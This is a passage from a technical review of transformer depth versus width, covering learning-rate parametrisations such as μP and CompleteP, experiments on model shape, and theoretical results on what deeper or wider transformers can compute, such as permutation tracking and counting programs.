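The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* found that it falls in proportion to T^−0.32, where T is the number of training tokens. Going from 6.4 billion tokens to 140 billion would cut it by almost two thirds. In the paper's largest runs, models with rates adjusted for depth and training length were 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a common baseline. Models with the same optimiser but no such adjustment were only 0.70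 times as efficient as that baseline.

### Correcting for width with μP

Researchers can search for the best learning rate at every size, but this takes a lot of compute for large models. The alternative is to use a parametrisation, a set of rules for changing the initial weights and learning rates with the model's size, so that settings tuned on a small model also work on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* applied one called maximal update parametrisation, or μP, to transformers trained with Adam.

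The learning-rate rule addresses the problem that may have affected BERT-xlarge. Quadrupling the width makes weight changes that line up move a matrix's output four times as far, so the learning rate must be divided by four. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the output becomes only about twice as large. Halving the initial weights, which divides their variance by four, compensates for this.

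If a model becomes m times as wide, the main rules for Adam are as follows.

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate in μP | Learning rate in standard practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table that turns tokens into vectors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Matrices inside the layers | Divided by m | Divided by m | Unchanged |
| Matrix that produces the predictions | Divided by m² | Divided by m | Unchanged |

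μP divides the initial variance of the last matrix by m² instead of the standard m. It also divides attention scores by the head size instead of its square root, because training aligns queries and keys too.

A single lower learning rate can't replace these rules. In a wide standard model, one training step changes the attention scores and final predictions too much, but changes the token vectors by the same amount as in a narrow model. A rate low enough to keep the scores and predictions stable leaves the token vectors almost untrained. This is why the 8,192-wide standard transformer did worse than its μP counterpart even at its best learning rate.

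*Tensor Programs V* shows how standard scaling can make width look harmful. Standard models got worse as they got wider at a high learning rate, and at a low rate they improved only up to a width of 2,048. Under μP, wider models had lower training loss throughout training, averaged over five seeds. A test with four-layer models from 256 to 32,768 wide gave the same result, except for a brief period early in training.

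The rules also helped at a larger scale. The researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The larger model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a version with the original settings, and performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the two 6.7-billion-parameter models also differed in how they encoded word positions and in numerical precision, so the tuning may not account for the whole gain.

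### Extending the correction to depth

μP does not fully correct for depth. In *Tensor Programs V*, learning rates carried over fairly well between small Pre-Norm models of different depths, but not between Post-Norm ones, and the best size for the initial weights changed with depth. The shift can be much larger in simpler networks. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) found that in residual networks without a depth correction, the best rate changed by several orders of magnitude as they got deeper.

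The usual remedy is to scale down what each part adds to the residual stream. In a model with L layers, the update becomes

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + L^(−a) × Fᵢ(Norm(xᵢ))

where the exponent a is between 1/2 and 1. At the start of training, the parts' outputs are roughly independent, so their variances add up to about L × L^(−2a). This stays bounded only if a is at least 1/2.

The learning rate follows from a second condition, that one training step should shift the final vector by the same amount at any depth. The changes in different layers tend to point in similar directions, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of layers. With L layers, a multiplier of L^(−a) and a learning rate of η, the total shift is proportional to L^(1−a) × η. Keeping this shift constant requires η to be proportional to L^(a−1).

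*Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) and *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) both use a = 1/2, and the second calls its version Depth-μP. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a = 1 and calls the result CompleteP. CompleteP also includes rules for weight decay, the gains in the normalisation steps and ε, a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

Suppose we have tuned an 8-layer model, found that 0.001 is the best learning rate, and want to train a 64-layer model of the same width. The new model is 8 times as deep, so the multiplier on each part's output is 1/√8 under Depth-μP and 1/8 under CompleteP.

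| Setting or effect at 64 layers | No depth correction | Depth-μP (a = 1/2) | CompleteP (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each part's output | 1 | 0.354 | 0.125 |
| Learning rate inside the layers | 0.001 | 0.000354 | 0.001 |
| Adam's ε, relative to 8 layers | 1 | 0.354 | 0.125 |
| Initial variance added by all parts, relative to 8 layers | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Shift from one training step, relative to 8 layers | 8 | 1 | 1 |

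Weight decay stays the same when only the depth changes. If we also doubled the width, the μP rules would halve the learning rate inside the layers, and CompleteP would double the weight decay there to keep the shrinkage per step constant.

In a Pre-Norm model without a correction, the final normalisation offsets part of the eightfold shift. The residual stream at the end is about √8 times as long as in the 8-layer model, so the shift is about 2.8 times as large relative to the stream. This suggests that the best learning rate without a correction is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of depth. Going from 8 layers to 24 should then multiply it by 0.58, close to the halving measured in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*.

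Both values of a satisfy the two conditions, so Dey and colleagues added a third to choose between them. When training changes both matrices in a part with two weight matrices, the change in the part's output has one term for each matrix's change and another for the product of the two changes. The ratio of the product term to the other terms is proportional to L^(a−1). With a = 1/2, this ratio is 2.8 times smaller at 64 layers than at 8, so each part learns almost linearly, which researchers call lazy learning. With a = 1, the ratio doesn't depend on depth.

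Experimental results differ on whether this matters in practice. In tests by Dey and colleagues, only a = 1 kept the best learning rate stable. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) also found that the best learning rate rose with depth under Depth-μP but not under CompleteP.

By contrast, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that both values of a worked, and that a = 1/2 gave a slightly lower loss in its largest model. It also found that the code published with CompleteP didn't follow CompleteP's rule for ε, which may have affected the earlier comparison. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, which used a different optimiser, Depth-μP was also the correction that kept the best learning rate nearly constant. Some correction is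 therefore needed, but the best value of a is still unsettled.

### The remaining penalty for depth

Dey and colleagues tested how much of the apparent harm from depth comes from poor settings. They trained models of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens, using the settings that worked best at 2 layers. Extra layers consistently lowered the loss under CompleteP, but not under standard scaling or Depth-μP.

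The group then compared models of different depths and widths with about the same number of parameters, excluding the token embeddings. It trained the 1.5-billion-parameter models on 20 tokens per parameter and the smaller models in the table on 200.

| Parameters | Layers compared | Extra loss of the deeper model under μP | Extra loss under CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 16 and 63 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
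| 300 million | 24 and 125 | 0.086 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 and 179 | 0.084 | 0.044 |

The depth correction removed almost half of the penalty at 1.5 billion parameters but only a seventh at 50 million. The deeper models were also much narrower (a width of 832 against 1,984 in the largest pair), which may explain the rest of the penalty. Remaining optimisation problems could also explain it, since Dey and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each shape. In Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE experiments, some designs still got worse beyond 96 layers after such tuning.

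The penalties in *The Depth Delusion* are much larger. At 1 billion parameters, Fahim and Karim's 80-layer model was about 13 times as wide as it was deep, and its loss was 0.157 nats above the best. Dey and colleagues estimate that under CompleteP, the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with similar proportions would be at most 1%, or about 0.02 nats, above the best. Even without a depth correction, the loss of their 179-layer model was only 0.084 nats above it. Both groups trained Pre-Norm models on SlimPajama, so depth alone is unlikely to have caused all of the larger penalty.

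The shared learning rate probably contributed, but it wouldn't necessarily favour the shallower models in these equal-sized comparisons. By the rough rules above, the best uncorrected rate inside the layers is inversely proportional to the width and to the square root of the depth. A model with twice as many layers and the same number of parameters is narrower by a factor of √2, so the two effects cancel. The learning rate is a clearer confound at width 512, where only the depth changes. At 7 billion parameters, the rate of 0.0003 may have suited neither model, and the same error in the rate tends to hurt deeper models more.

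Other settings, such as the learning rate, could matter as well. Dey and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0039 for the token vectors, 13 times the rate that Fahim and Karim used for the whole model. Their 32-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.286 after 34 billion tokens, slightly better than the 2.298 of Fahim and Karim's 32-layer model, which had over four times as many parameters and supposedly four times as much data. The comparison is rough, because Dey and colleagues used sequences twice as long. But it suggests that the 7-billion-parameter models either trained poorly or received far fewer than 140 billion tokens, so their ranking may not hold for well-trained models.

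*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also contradicts the logarithmic limit. It compared two models with 1.01 billion parameters outside the token tables, one with 36 layers and a wider one with 9. The deeper model was consistently better, even though it has about twice as many layers as the logarithmic formula allows for its width.

Fahim and Karim's advice to increase width faster than depth has more support than their limit of about 20 layers. In Dey and colleagues' experiments, CompleteP made a much wider range of shapes nearly as good as the best one, but it didn't change which shape was best. The best shape had 16 layers and a width of 512 at 50 million parameters, and 32 layers and a width of 1,984 at 1.5 billion. The best width thus grew almost fourfold while the best depth doubled, which fits Levine and colleagues' theory that larger models should be wider relative to their depth.

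## Dividing a fixed number of parameters between depth and width

With a fixed number of parameters, adding layers to a transformer requires making it narrower. A transformer has about 12 × depth × width² parameters, so halving the width allows four times as many layers. When two models have the same number of parameters but different shapes, each can generally represent some functions that the other can't, so either one may do worse because of its limited expressiveness.

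### A weak effect of shape on the loss

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of models with the same number of parameters varied by only a few per cent over a wide range of depth-to-width ratios. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme ratios clearly departed from the trend.

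A 3% difference still matters, because under their scaling law, lowering the loss by that much takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. A poor shape could therefore cancel the benefit of making a model 50% larger, but not the benefit of making it four times as large, which should lower the loss by about 10%.

The result also depends on counting parameters without the table that turns tokens into vectors. When Kaplan and colleagues included the table, depth seemed to matter a great deal. For the same total, a shallow, wide model has a larger table, which leaves fewer parameters for its layers.

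### What attention can represent at each depth

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, explained the weak effect of depth by expressiveness instead of optimisation. They measured how well a network can combine information from different tokens. Split the input tokens into two equal groups, A and B. The separation rank of a function y is the smallest number R for which

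y(A, B) = g₁(A) × h₁(B) + … + g_R(A) × h_R(B)

where each g depends only on A and each h only on B. If the groups are single numbers a and b, then a × b has rank 1, a + b has rank 2, and (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² has rank 3. A higher rank allows more complicated dependencies between the groups.

To make the analysis tractable, Levine and colleagues removed the softmax, the normalisation and the nonlinear step in the feed-forward part. A layer then multiplies queries, keys and values, each of which is a linear function of its input. One layer therefore computes a polynomial of degree 3, and L layers compute one of degree 3^L. For a network of width d with H heads per layer, they proved that almost every setting of the weights gives a separation rank within these bounds:

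If L < log₃ d: 3^(L−2) × (log₃(d − H) − L + 1.37) ≤ log₃(rank) ≤ ½(3^L − 1) × log₃(d + H)

If L > log₃ d: about ½dL ≤ log₃(rank) ≤ about 2dL

The second line omits smaller correction terms. Below the threshold of log₃ d layers, each new layer roughly triples the logarithm of the rank, while extra width raises it only slightly. Above the threshold, the logarithm grows in proportion to both depth and width, so neither has a clear advantage.

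The threshold is 5.7 layers at a width of 512 and 8.6 layers at GPT-3's width of 12,288. Below it, width is a very poor substitute for depth. In *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*, the conference version of the paper, Levine and colleagues compared shallower networks with a 6-layer network of width 1,000. To match its separation rank, a 3-layer network would need a width of about 200,000, and a 2-layer network would need a width of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

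The proof of the lower bounds uses a matrix of the network's outputs, with a row for each of many settings of A and a column for each of many settings of B. A function with separation rank R produces a matrix of rank at most R, so a high-rank matrix proves a high separation rank. Whether the matrix has a given rank depends on polynomials in the weights, so if one choice of weights gives a high rank, almost every choice does.

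One good choice was therefore enough. The one they found makes the network take the dot product of a vector from A and a vector from B and raise it to the power 3^(L−2). The rank of the resulting matrix can be as high as the number of different terms in the expanded power. For example, with two entries per vector, (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)² expands into three terms. A network with a width of about 200 can use vectors with 100 entries, which gives the following numbers.

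| Layers | Power | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10⁵ |
| 4 | 9 | 10¹³ |
| 5 | 27 | 10²⁷ |
| 6 | 81 | 10⁵³ |
| 7 | 243 | 10⁸⁸ |
| 8 | 729 | 10¹³⁰ |
| 9 | 2,187 | 10¹⁷⁶ |

Up to five layers, each new layer more than doubles the exponent. Each later layer adds at most 47 to it, because vectors with only 100 entries limit how fast new combinations can be added. The change comes near the theoretical threshold of 4.8 layers for this width.

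The simplifications limit how far the theorem applies to real transformers. Levine and colleagues defend them by citing a model that ran all its attention parts before any of its feed-forward parts and did almost as well as an ordinary one (perplexity 18.82 against 18.63), but that model kept its nonlinear steps. Feed-forward parts also hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard layer, yet they have no role of their own in the analysis.

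Separation rank also counts every term, however small, so a shallower network with a much lower rank might still closely approximate the same function. The theorem also gives no reason to expect extra layers to do harm, since the rank keeps rising with depth above the threshold.

### The best depth in experiments

Levine and colleagues then trained ordinary language models, with all the missing parts restored, on Wikipedia, books and web text. The models had 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 or 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million parameters. For each depth, they looked for the width at which a deeper model with the same number of parameters began to perform better.

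| Layers compared | Width of the shallower model at the transition | Approximate parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 12 | 214 | 3.3 million |
| 12 and 18 | 308 | 14 million |
| 18 and 24 | 436 | 41 million |
| 24 and 30 | 572 | 94 million |
| 30 and 36 | 824 | 244 million |

The deeper model had the lower loss only above these sizes, and the smallest deep models did worse than shallower ones. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the loss barely changed when the group retrained 11 of the models three times each.

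The theorem doesn't predict that deeper models will do worse, and the experiments don't show why they did. The narrowest 48-layer model had a width of only 44 and two heads of size 22, so the low-rank bottleneck may have limited it. It may also have trained badly.

In the experiments, the transition width grew exponentially with depth, as the theorem suggests, but by only about 6% per layer. Under the theorem, each additional layer triples the required width, so a 30-layer network would need a width of about 200 trillion to stay below the threshold. The theorem may therefore explain why the growth is exponential, but it can't be used to calculate the transition widths.

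Levine and colleagues used the fitted curve to recommend shapes for much larger models. For 175 billion parameters, the curve gives 80 layers and a width of 13,500, so GPT-3, with 96 layers, would be slightly too deep. For 6.7 billion parameters, it gives 54 layers and a width of 3,150. In *The Depth Delusion*, however, the 64-layer model with 7 billion parameters did worse than the 32-layer model, although its shape was closer to this recommendation.

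These are long extrapolations, since GPT-3 is about 700 times as large as the largest model at a measured transition. At smaller sizes, the curve gives about 20 layers for 50 million parameters and 43 for 1.5 billion, somewhat more than the 16 and 32 layers that Dey and colleagues later found best.

### Deep, narrow models on downstream tasks

Many developers care less about pretraining loss than about how a model performs after further training on a particular task (fine-tuning). In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained many shapes of T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, on web text, then fine-tuned them on 17 language tasks. Pretraining loss depended mainly on size, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but scores after fine-tuning depended strongly on shape.

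The table compares standard T5 models with deeper versions of the next smaller model. The score is the average result on the GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD benchmarks.

| Model | Layers in each stack | Parameters | Pretraining loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 223 million | 1.752 | 79.2 |
| Deeper Small | 24 | 193 million | 1.783 | 79.9 |
| Large | 24 | 738 million | 1.605 | 82.9 |
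| Deeper Base | 36 | 621 million | 1.626 | 82.9 |
| XL | 24 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.4 |
| Deeper Large | 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.3 |
| XXL | 24 | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 85.2 |
| Deeper XL | 32 | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.4 |

In every pair, the deeper model had fewer parameters and a slightly higher pretraining loss, but scored at least as well after fine-tuning. But only the comparisons with Base and Large trade depth for width. XL and XXL have the same width as the deeper models they are compared with, and get their extra parameters from larger feed-forward layers and more or larger attention heads.

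XL scored lower than a model with just over a third of its parameters, even though XL had the lower pretraining loss. A failure to optimise that loss therefore can't explain XL's lower score. The cause must be either how well its weights suited the new tasks or the fine-tuning itself.

Tay and colleagues recommended adding layers before enlarging anything else, but found that the gain in efficiency levelled off at 32 to 36 layers. Depth also limits parallel computation, because each layer needs the output of the one before it, whereas many chips can work on a wide layer at once.

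Researchers at Meta reached a similar conclusion for models small enough to run on phones. In *MobileLLM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained nine models with about 125 million parameters and ten with about 350 million. The deeper, narrower models generally did better on tests of common sense, question answering and reading comprehension. At 125 million parameters, models with 30 or even 42 layers clearly beat those with 12, the usual depth at that size.

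Some of this gain may come from smaller token tables, because the *MobileLLM* comparison held the total number of parameters fixed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and separate tables for input and output, reducing the width from 768 to 512 frees about 16 million parameters for the layers. The tables can't explain the advantage of the 36-layer model in *Index SLM Technical Report*, because that comparison left them out of the parameter count. But the comparison doesn't show where the benefit of depth ends. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Petty and colleagues that found diminishing returns from depth at a fixed size.

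The best ratio of depth to width also depends on the residual connections. *DepthBench* (2026) compared models with different depths and widths but about the same number of parameters and the same training budget. Models with Hyper-Connections or the full version of Attention Residuals consistently improved as they became deeper and narrower. Ordinary Pre-Norm models, and most variants that changed only the normalisation, gained much less or got worse.

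Depth and width alone may not determine the best shape. Hyper-Connections and Attention Residuals may help deep models train, and they also let each layer draw on more than one vector per token, which could ease the limit on width that Levine and colleagues described. *DepthBench* links the gains to layers that do more distinct work, not just to easier training.

### Layers of unequal width

Most studies of shape give every layer the same width. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, instead made the first and last layers wide and the middle ones narrow. The width shrinks by a constant factor per layer until three quarters of the way through the model, where it reaches 30% of the uniform-width model's, then grows again. In their 40-layer, 2-billion-parameter model, the narrowest layer is 480 wide, compared with 1,600 for every layer of the uniform-width model.

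The residual stream stays as wide as the widest layer. A narrow layer reads and changes only the first entries of each vector, and the rest stay unchanged until a wider layer uses them.

Unequal widths save some computation even when the number of parameters is the same. A layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, so two layers with widths of 1,265 and 632 have about as many parameters as two layers with a width of 1,000, but their average width is only 949. The computation for comparing tokens with one another and the memory for storing keys and values during text generation are both proportional to the average width, so both fall by about 5%.

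| Parameters | Loss with equal widths | Loss with a narrow middle |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 |

The models with a narrow middle also used about 3% less computation. Wu and colleagues fitted curves to these results and estimated that a model with a narrow middle could match the loss of the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model with 22% less computation. At 500 million parameters, they also tried models that were widest in the middle, at the start or at the end, and all did worse than the model with a narrow middle.

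The gain depends heavily on how vectors regain their full width. Filling the missing entries with zeros, instead of carrying the old ones forward, raised the loss at 500 million parameters from 3.099 to 3.124. Filling them with a learned matrix raised it to 3.150, worse than the ordinary model. The benefit therefore comes partly from letting information bypass the narrow layers. Turning the theoretical savings into faster training would require new software, because current systems work best with layers of equal size.

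### Parallel branches of full layers

In *Multi-Branch Transformer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model starts with an ordinary stack of layers, then splits into two to four parallel branches, each with its own sequence of complete layers. The model normalises the branches' outputs, joins them end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix that restores the original width. A final ordinary stack produces the prediction.

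They tested the design on mixture-of-experts models with 0.8 to 2.1 billion parameters. Each feed-forward part contains 64 small networks, and each token uses only eight of them. The table gives results for five models at the size where the ordinary version has about 1.6 billion parameters. All five used nearly the same computation. Depth is the number of layers on the longest path.

| Arrangement | Width of the middle layers | Layers in total | Depth | Loss |
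|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stack | 1,280 | 16 | 16 | 2.471 |
| Two branches | 1,280 | 16 | 12 | 2.445 |
| Four branches | 1,280 | 16 | 10 | 2.451 |
| Two branches, narrower | 1,024 | 20 | 14 | 2.436 |
| Four branches, narrower | 896 | 24 | 12 | 2.449 |

The best two-branch models with full-width layers had about a third of their layers in the branches. According to fitted curves, an ordinary model would need 1.23 times as much computation to match their loss. Branches in the middle of the model worked better than branches at the start or end.

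Li and colleagues' final design used narrower branches that share keys and values at each depth but keep their own queries. Ordinary models needed 1.16 to 1.26 times as much computation to match it. Sharing also reduced the memory needed to store keys and values by 19–34% compared with an ordinary model, and text generation was up to 51% faster.

A shallower, wider stack does not provide the same benefit as two branches. Li and colleagues trained one set of controls with fewer, wider layers throughout and another with a single wide stack in place of the branches. The two-branch models beat both at all four sizes. Learning rates are also unlikely to explain the difference, because they tuned the ordinary models' rates at every size but reused a single tuned value for the branched ones.

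These results show that a model can do better with fewer layers in sequence, even when the total number of layers and the width of each layer stay the same. They don't show whether the ordinary models were less expressive or harder to train, since a sequence of 16 layers and the same layers arranged in branches can't in general reproduce each other.

### How much harm a poor shape can do

The split between depth and width is a plausible explanation when the worse model is about as large as the better one, or only moderately larger, as with the narrow 64-layer model in *The Depth Delusion*.

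The division of parameters between depth and width is a poor explanation for the failure of BERT-xlarge, which had nearly four times as many parameters as BERT-large. Its hidden size was about 85 times its number of layers, well within the range of 33 to 715 over which Kaplan and colleagues found that loss differed by at most 3%.

Adding layers without changing the width may help little if the model is too narrow to use them, but it does not necessarily raise the loss. By Levine and colleagues' curve, a width of 128 is too small to justify even six layers, yet the LayerRoPE models of that width improved almost steadily as depth increased to 512 layers.

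## Computation tasks that need depth, and deep models that fail to learn them

Nobody knows how many layers a model needs to predict web text well, so when a deeper language model does worse, it is hard to tell how much its extra layers could have helped. For some artificial tasks, however, researchers have proved how many layers are enough. If a model with that many layers still fails, a lack of depth can't be the reason.

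### Multiplying out permutations

Many of these tasks require the model to keep track of something that changes. For example, the letters ABCDE might be rearranged by two moves. One rotates the first three letters one place to the left, and the other does the same to the last three. Making the first move and then the second gives BCADE and then BCDEA, but the opposite order ends in BDAEC. A model that only counted how often each move was made would give the same answer for both orders, so it would get at least one wrong.

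Each move is an element of the group A5, which consists of the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. In a word problem, the model reads a sequence of group elements and, at every position, must give the product of all the elements so far. This is easy for some groups, such as C60, where the operation is addition modulo 60. A running total is enough there, so the inputs 51, 20, 4, 49 have the answers 51, 11, 15, 4.

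The permutations of three objects, S3, are harder because the order in which they are applied matters, but the problem still splits into two easy ones. The model can track whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and track a rotation whose direction depends on whether that number is odd or even. A5 doesn't split into simpler parts, which makes it the standard hard case. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the hardest problems of this type for sequences of every length, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹).

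For sequences of limited length, a modest number of layers is enough. A model can multiply neighbouring elements in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 3 rounds for 8 elements and 10 rounds for 1,024. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this idea into an explicit transformer, with slightly idealised attention and normalisation. For a sequence of n elements, it has

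4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 elements and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000.

### Deeper models on A5

*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, March 2026) trained models with 1 to 8 layers on A5 sequences of up to 128 elements, and recorded the longest sequence each model could solve with over 90% accuracy.

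They tested transformers, gated linear attention (GLA) and Signed Mamba. The last two replace attention with a running state. At each token, they multiply the entries of the state by numbers that depend on the token, then add a new term. In Signed Mamba, the multipliers can be negative.

The transformers improved with depth, following the theoretical trend. GLA and Signed Mamba improved only up to four or five layers. Signed Mamba solved sequences of up to 35 elements with five layers, did no better with six or seven, and reached only 36 with eight. By the researchers' theory, five layers are enough for 31 elements and eight for 255.

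Heo and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest limited numerical precision and gradient-based training as possible factors. Poor generalisation is unlikely to be the cause, because they measured accuracy on the training sequences. Where a deeper model did worse than a shallower one, training probably failed, since residual connections let extra layers learn to leave their input unchanged. Where accuracy merely stopped improving with depth, width could also be the limit. In the theoretical construction, the size of the state can grow exponentially with sequence length, far beyond what real models can hold.

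Another experiment turned A5 into a geometry problem, in which the model had to predict where a point on a sphere ends up after a series of rotations. The gains from depth again levelled off for GLA and Signed Mamba, this time beyond six layers, and the deep transformers trained inconsistently. Trying more learning rates, widths and batch sizes for the deeper models didn't help, so a badly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation here than in *The Depth Delusion*.

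Merrill and Sabharwal saw no such plateau in larger transformers. They trained models of width 512 with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences, and found the longest prefix that each could solve with at least 95% accuracy on new sequences. The depth d needed for n elements was about

d = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

Doubling the sequence length took about five more layers, close to the four in the paper's construction. On the fitted line, 6 layers can handle about 23 elements and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less. In six-layer models, each doubling of the width added only about seven elements, so matching the 24-layer model would take a width of hundreds of trillions if the trend continued. The results come from the best of several random seeds for each model size, so they show what deep transformers can learn, but not how often they fail to learn it.

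In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation problems as code, which looks more like ordinary text, with occasional print statements that reveal the current values. Transformers still failed, while suitable models with a running state did well.

### Strings that need one more layer each

The limit on fixed-depth transformers for A5 depends on a conjecture. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved without relying on one that every additional layer lets a transformer recognise something new. The transformers in this proof round every number to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention. Without this exception, all attention weights would round to zero in a long enough sequence.

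C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs look back at a sequence only by counting the positions that meet some condition. To check that brackets match, for example, a program can compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It must also count the positions at which closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones, and check that there are none. This second check puts one count inside another, so the program has depth two. Yang and colleagues proved that a C-RASP program of depth k can recognise a set of strings exactly when a transformer with k layers can. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a width of about twice the number of variables in the program is enough for a transformer to implement it.

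Yang and colleagues distinguished what transformers of different depths can compute by using strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The string aabbba has three blocks. A transformer needs at least k layers to recognise strings with exactly k blocks, and k layers are enough.

The proof starts from the fact that a program of depth one compares only totals, so it is essentially insensitive to order. Given a deeper program, Yang and colleagues find a long stretch of the string over which its innermost comparisons never change. They replace these comparisons with constants, which removes one level of counting, and repeat until only one level is left. The remaining program would still have to distinguish two strings with the same letters in a different order, one with two more blocks than the other, which a program of depth one cannot do.

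No fixed width makes up for a missing layer here, though this holds only if the strings can be arbitrarily long. In Levine and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, depth loses its clear advantage over width beyond a threshold.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with transformers of 1 to 10 layers. At each position, the model had to decide whether the string could end there, which takes two fewer layers than recognising whole strings. They trained the models on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right at every position.

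| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with exactly enough | Accuracy with 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 7 | 66% | 95% | 93% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| 11 | 9 | 31% | 96% | 89% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% | 62% |

Trained models follow the prediction closely up to about 11 blocks. Models with one layer too few still get many strings right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these strings have at most 400 symbols.

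The 10-layer model has enough layers for 12 blocks, so its 62% accuracy there needs another explanation. On 11 blocks, accuracy fell from 96% with 9 layers to 89% with 10. With only 800 training strings, the cause could be poor generalisation as well as an optimisation failure. The experiment also used no positional encodings, which mark each token's position. The theory covers several common encodings, but for a different set of strings.

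### When width can replace depth

For other tasks, width can substitute for depth. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave transformers a graph as one token per node, with each token listing that node's connections. They showed that a constant number of layers can solve many problems if the width grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

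A transformer can decide in two layers whether a graph of n nodes is one large cycle or two separate cycles of half the size, if each token's vector is wide enough to hold all n edges. Attention copies the edges into a single token's vector, and the feed-forward part then works out the answer. If the width grows more slowly than n, for example as n^0.9, a widely used conjecture implies that the number of layers must grow with log n.

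To decide whether an arbitrary graph is connected, the model can first compress each node's list of connections with a random projection. This works with high probability when the width grows only slightly faster than n.

This result is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that, again assuming a standard conjecture, a fixed-depth transformer can't solve graph connectivity even if its width grows as a power of n. The two results make different assumptions about the feed-forward part. Merrill and Sabharwal use an ordinary one with two weight matrices, whereas Yehudai and colleagues assume that it can compute any function of a token's vector. A single feed-forward step in their construction can therefore compute what would take an ordinary transformer many layers.

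Depth isn't always a cheap substitute for width either. If each token holds one node's connections, finding two nodes that point to each other requires

width × bits per number × heads × layers

to grow at least in proportion to n. A model with a much smaller width would need far more than log n layers.

Yehudai and colleagues compared five models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. On connectivity in graphs of 100 nodes, all five reached about the same training loss and accuracy, but the shallow ones ran much faster.

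### Arithmetic with 12 and 24 layers

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2-style models on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. A three-step problem might be a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give c without writing out the steps.

When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, a 12-layer model solved every problem of up to five steps and 99% of six-step problems, which were absent from its training data. Lin and colleagues replaced vectors inside the model, observed the effect, and found that it computed the steps one after another, passing each result on to deeper layers.

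Shuffling the equations in the training data reduced accuracy on five-step problems to about 40%. Doubling the number of layers to 24 did not improve accuracy.

The errors suggest that the model had learned a shortcut. In the example above, it can get c directly from 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, without working out a or b. This fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the value of a then has to change sign. On five-step problems in calculation order, the 12-layer model trained on shuffled data got 92% right when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was and 4% when two were.

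The 24-layer model did better when Lin and colleagues started it from the pretrained weights of GPT-2 instead of random ones, solving 98% of the problems with one subtracted variable. It still solved only 5% of those with four, but more training data raised this to 25% and then 47%. Since the architecture was the same, a lack of expressiveness can't explain why the model trained from random weights failed. The gain from extra data suggests poor generalisation, though the starting weights also mattered.

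### Telling "cannot represent" from "did not learn"

A failed training run doesn't show that a model lacks the expressiveness for a task. The following tests can provide better evidence.

| Test | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights by hand | It can represent a solution | Other weights might still work |
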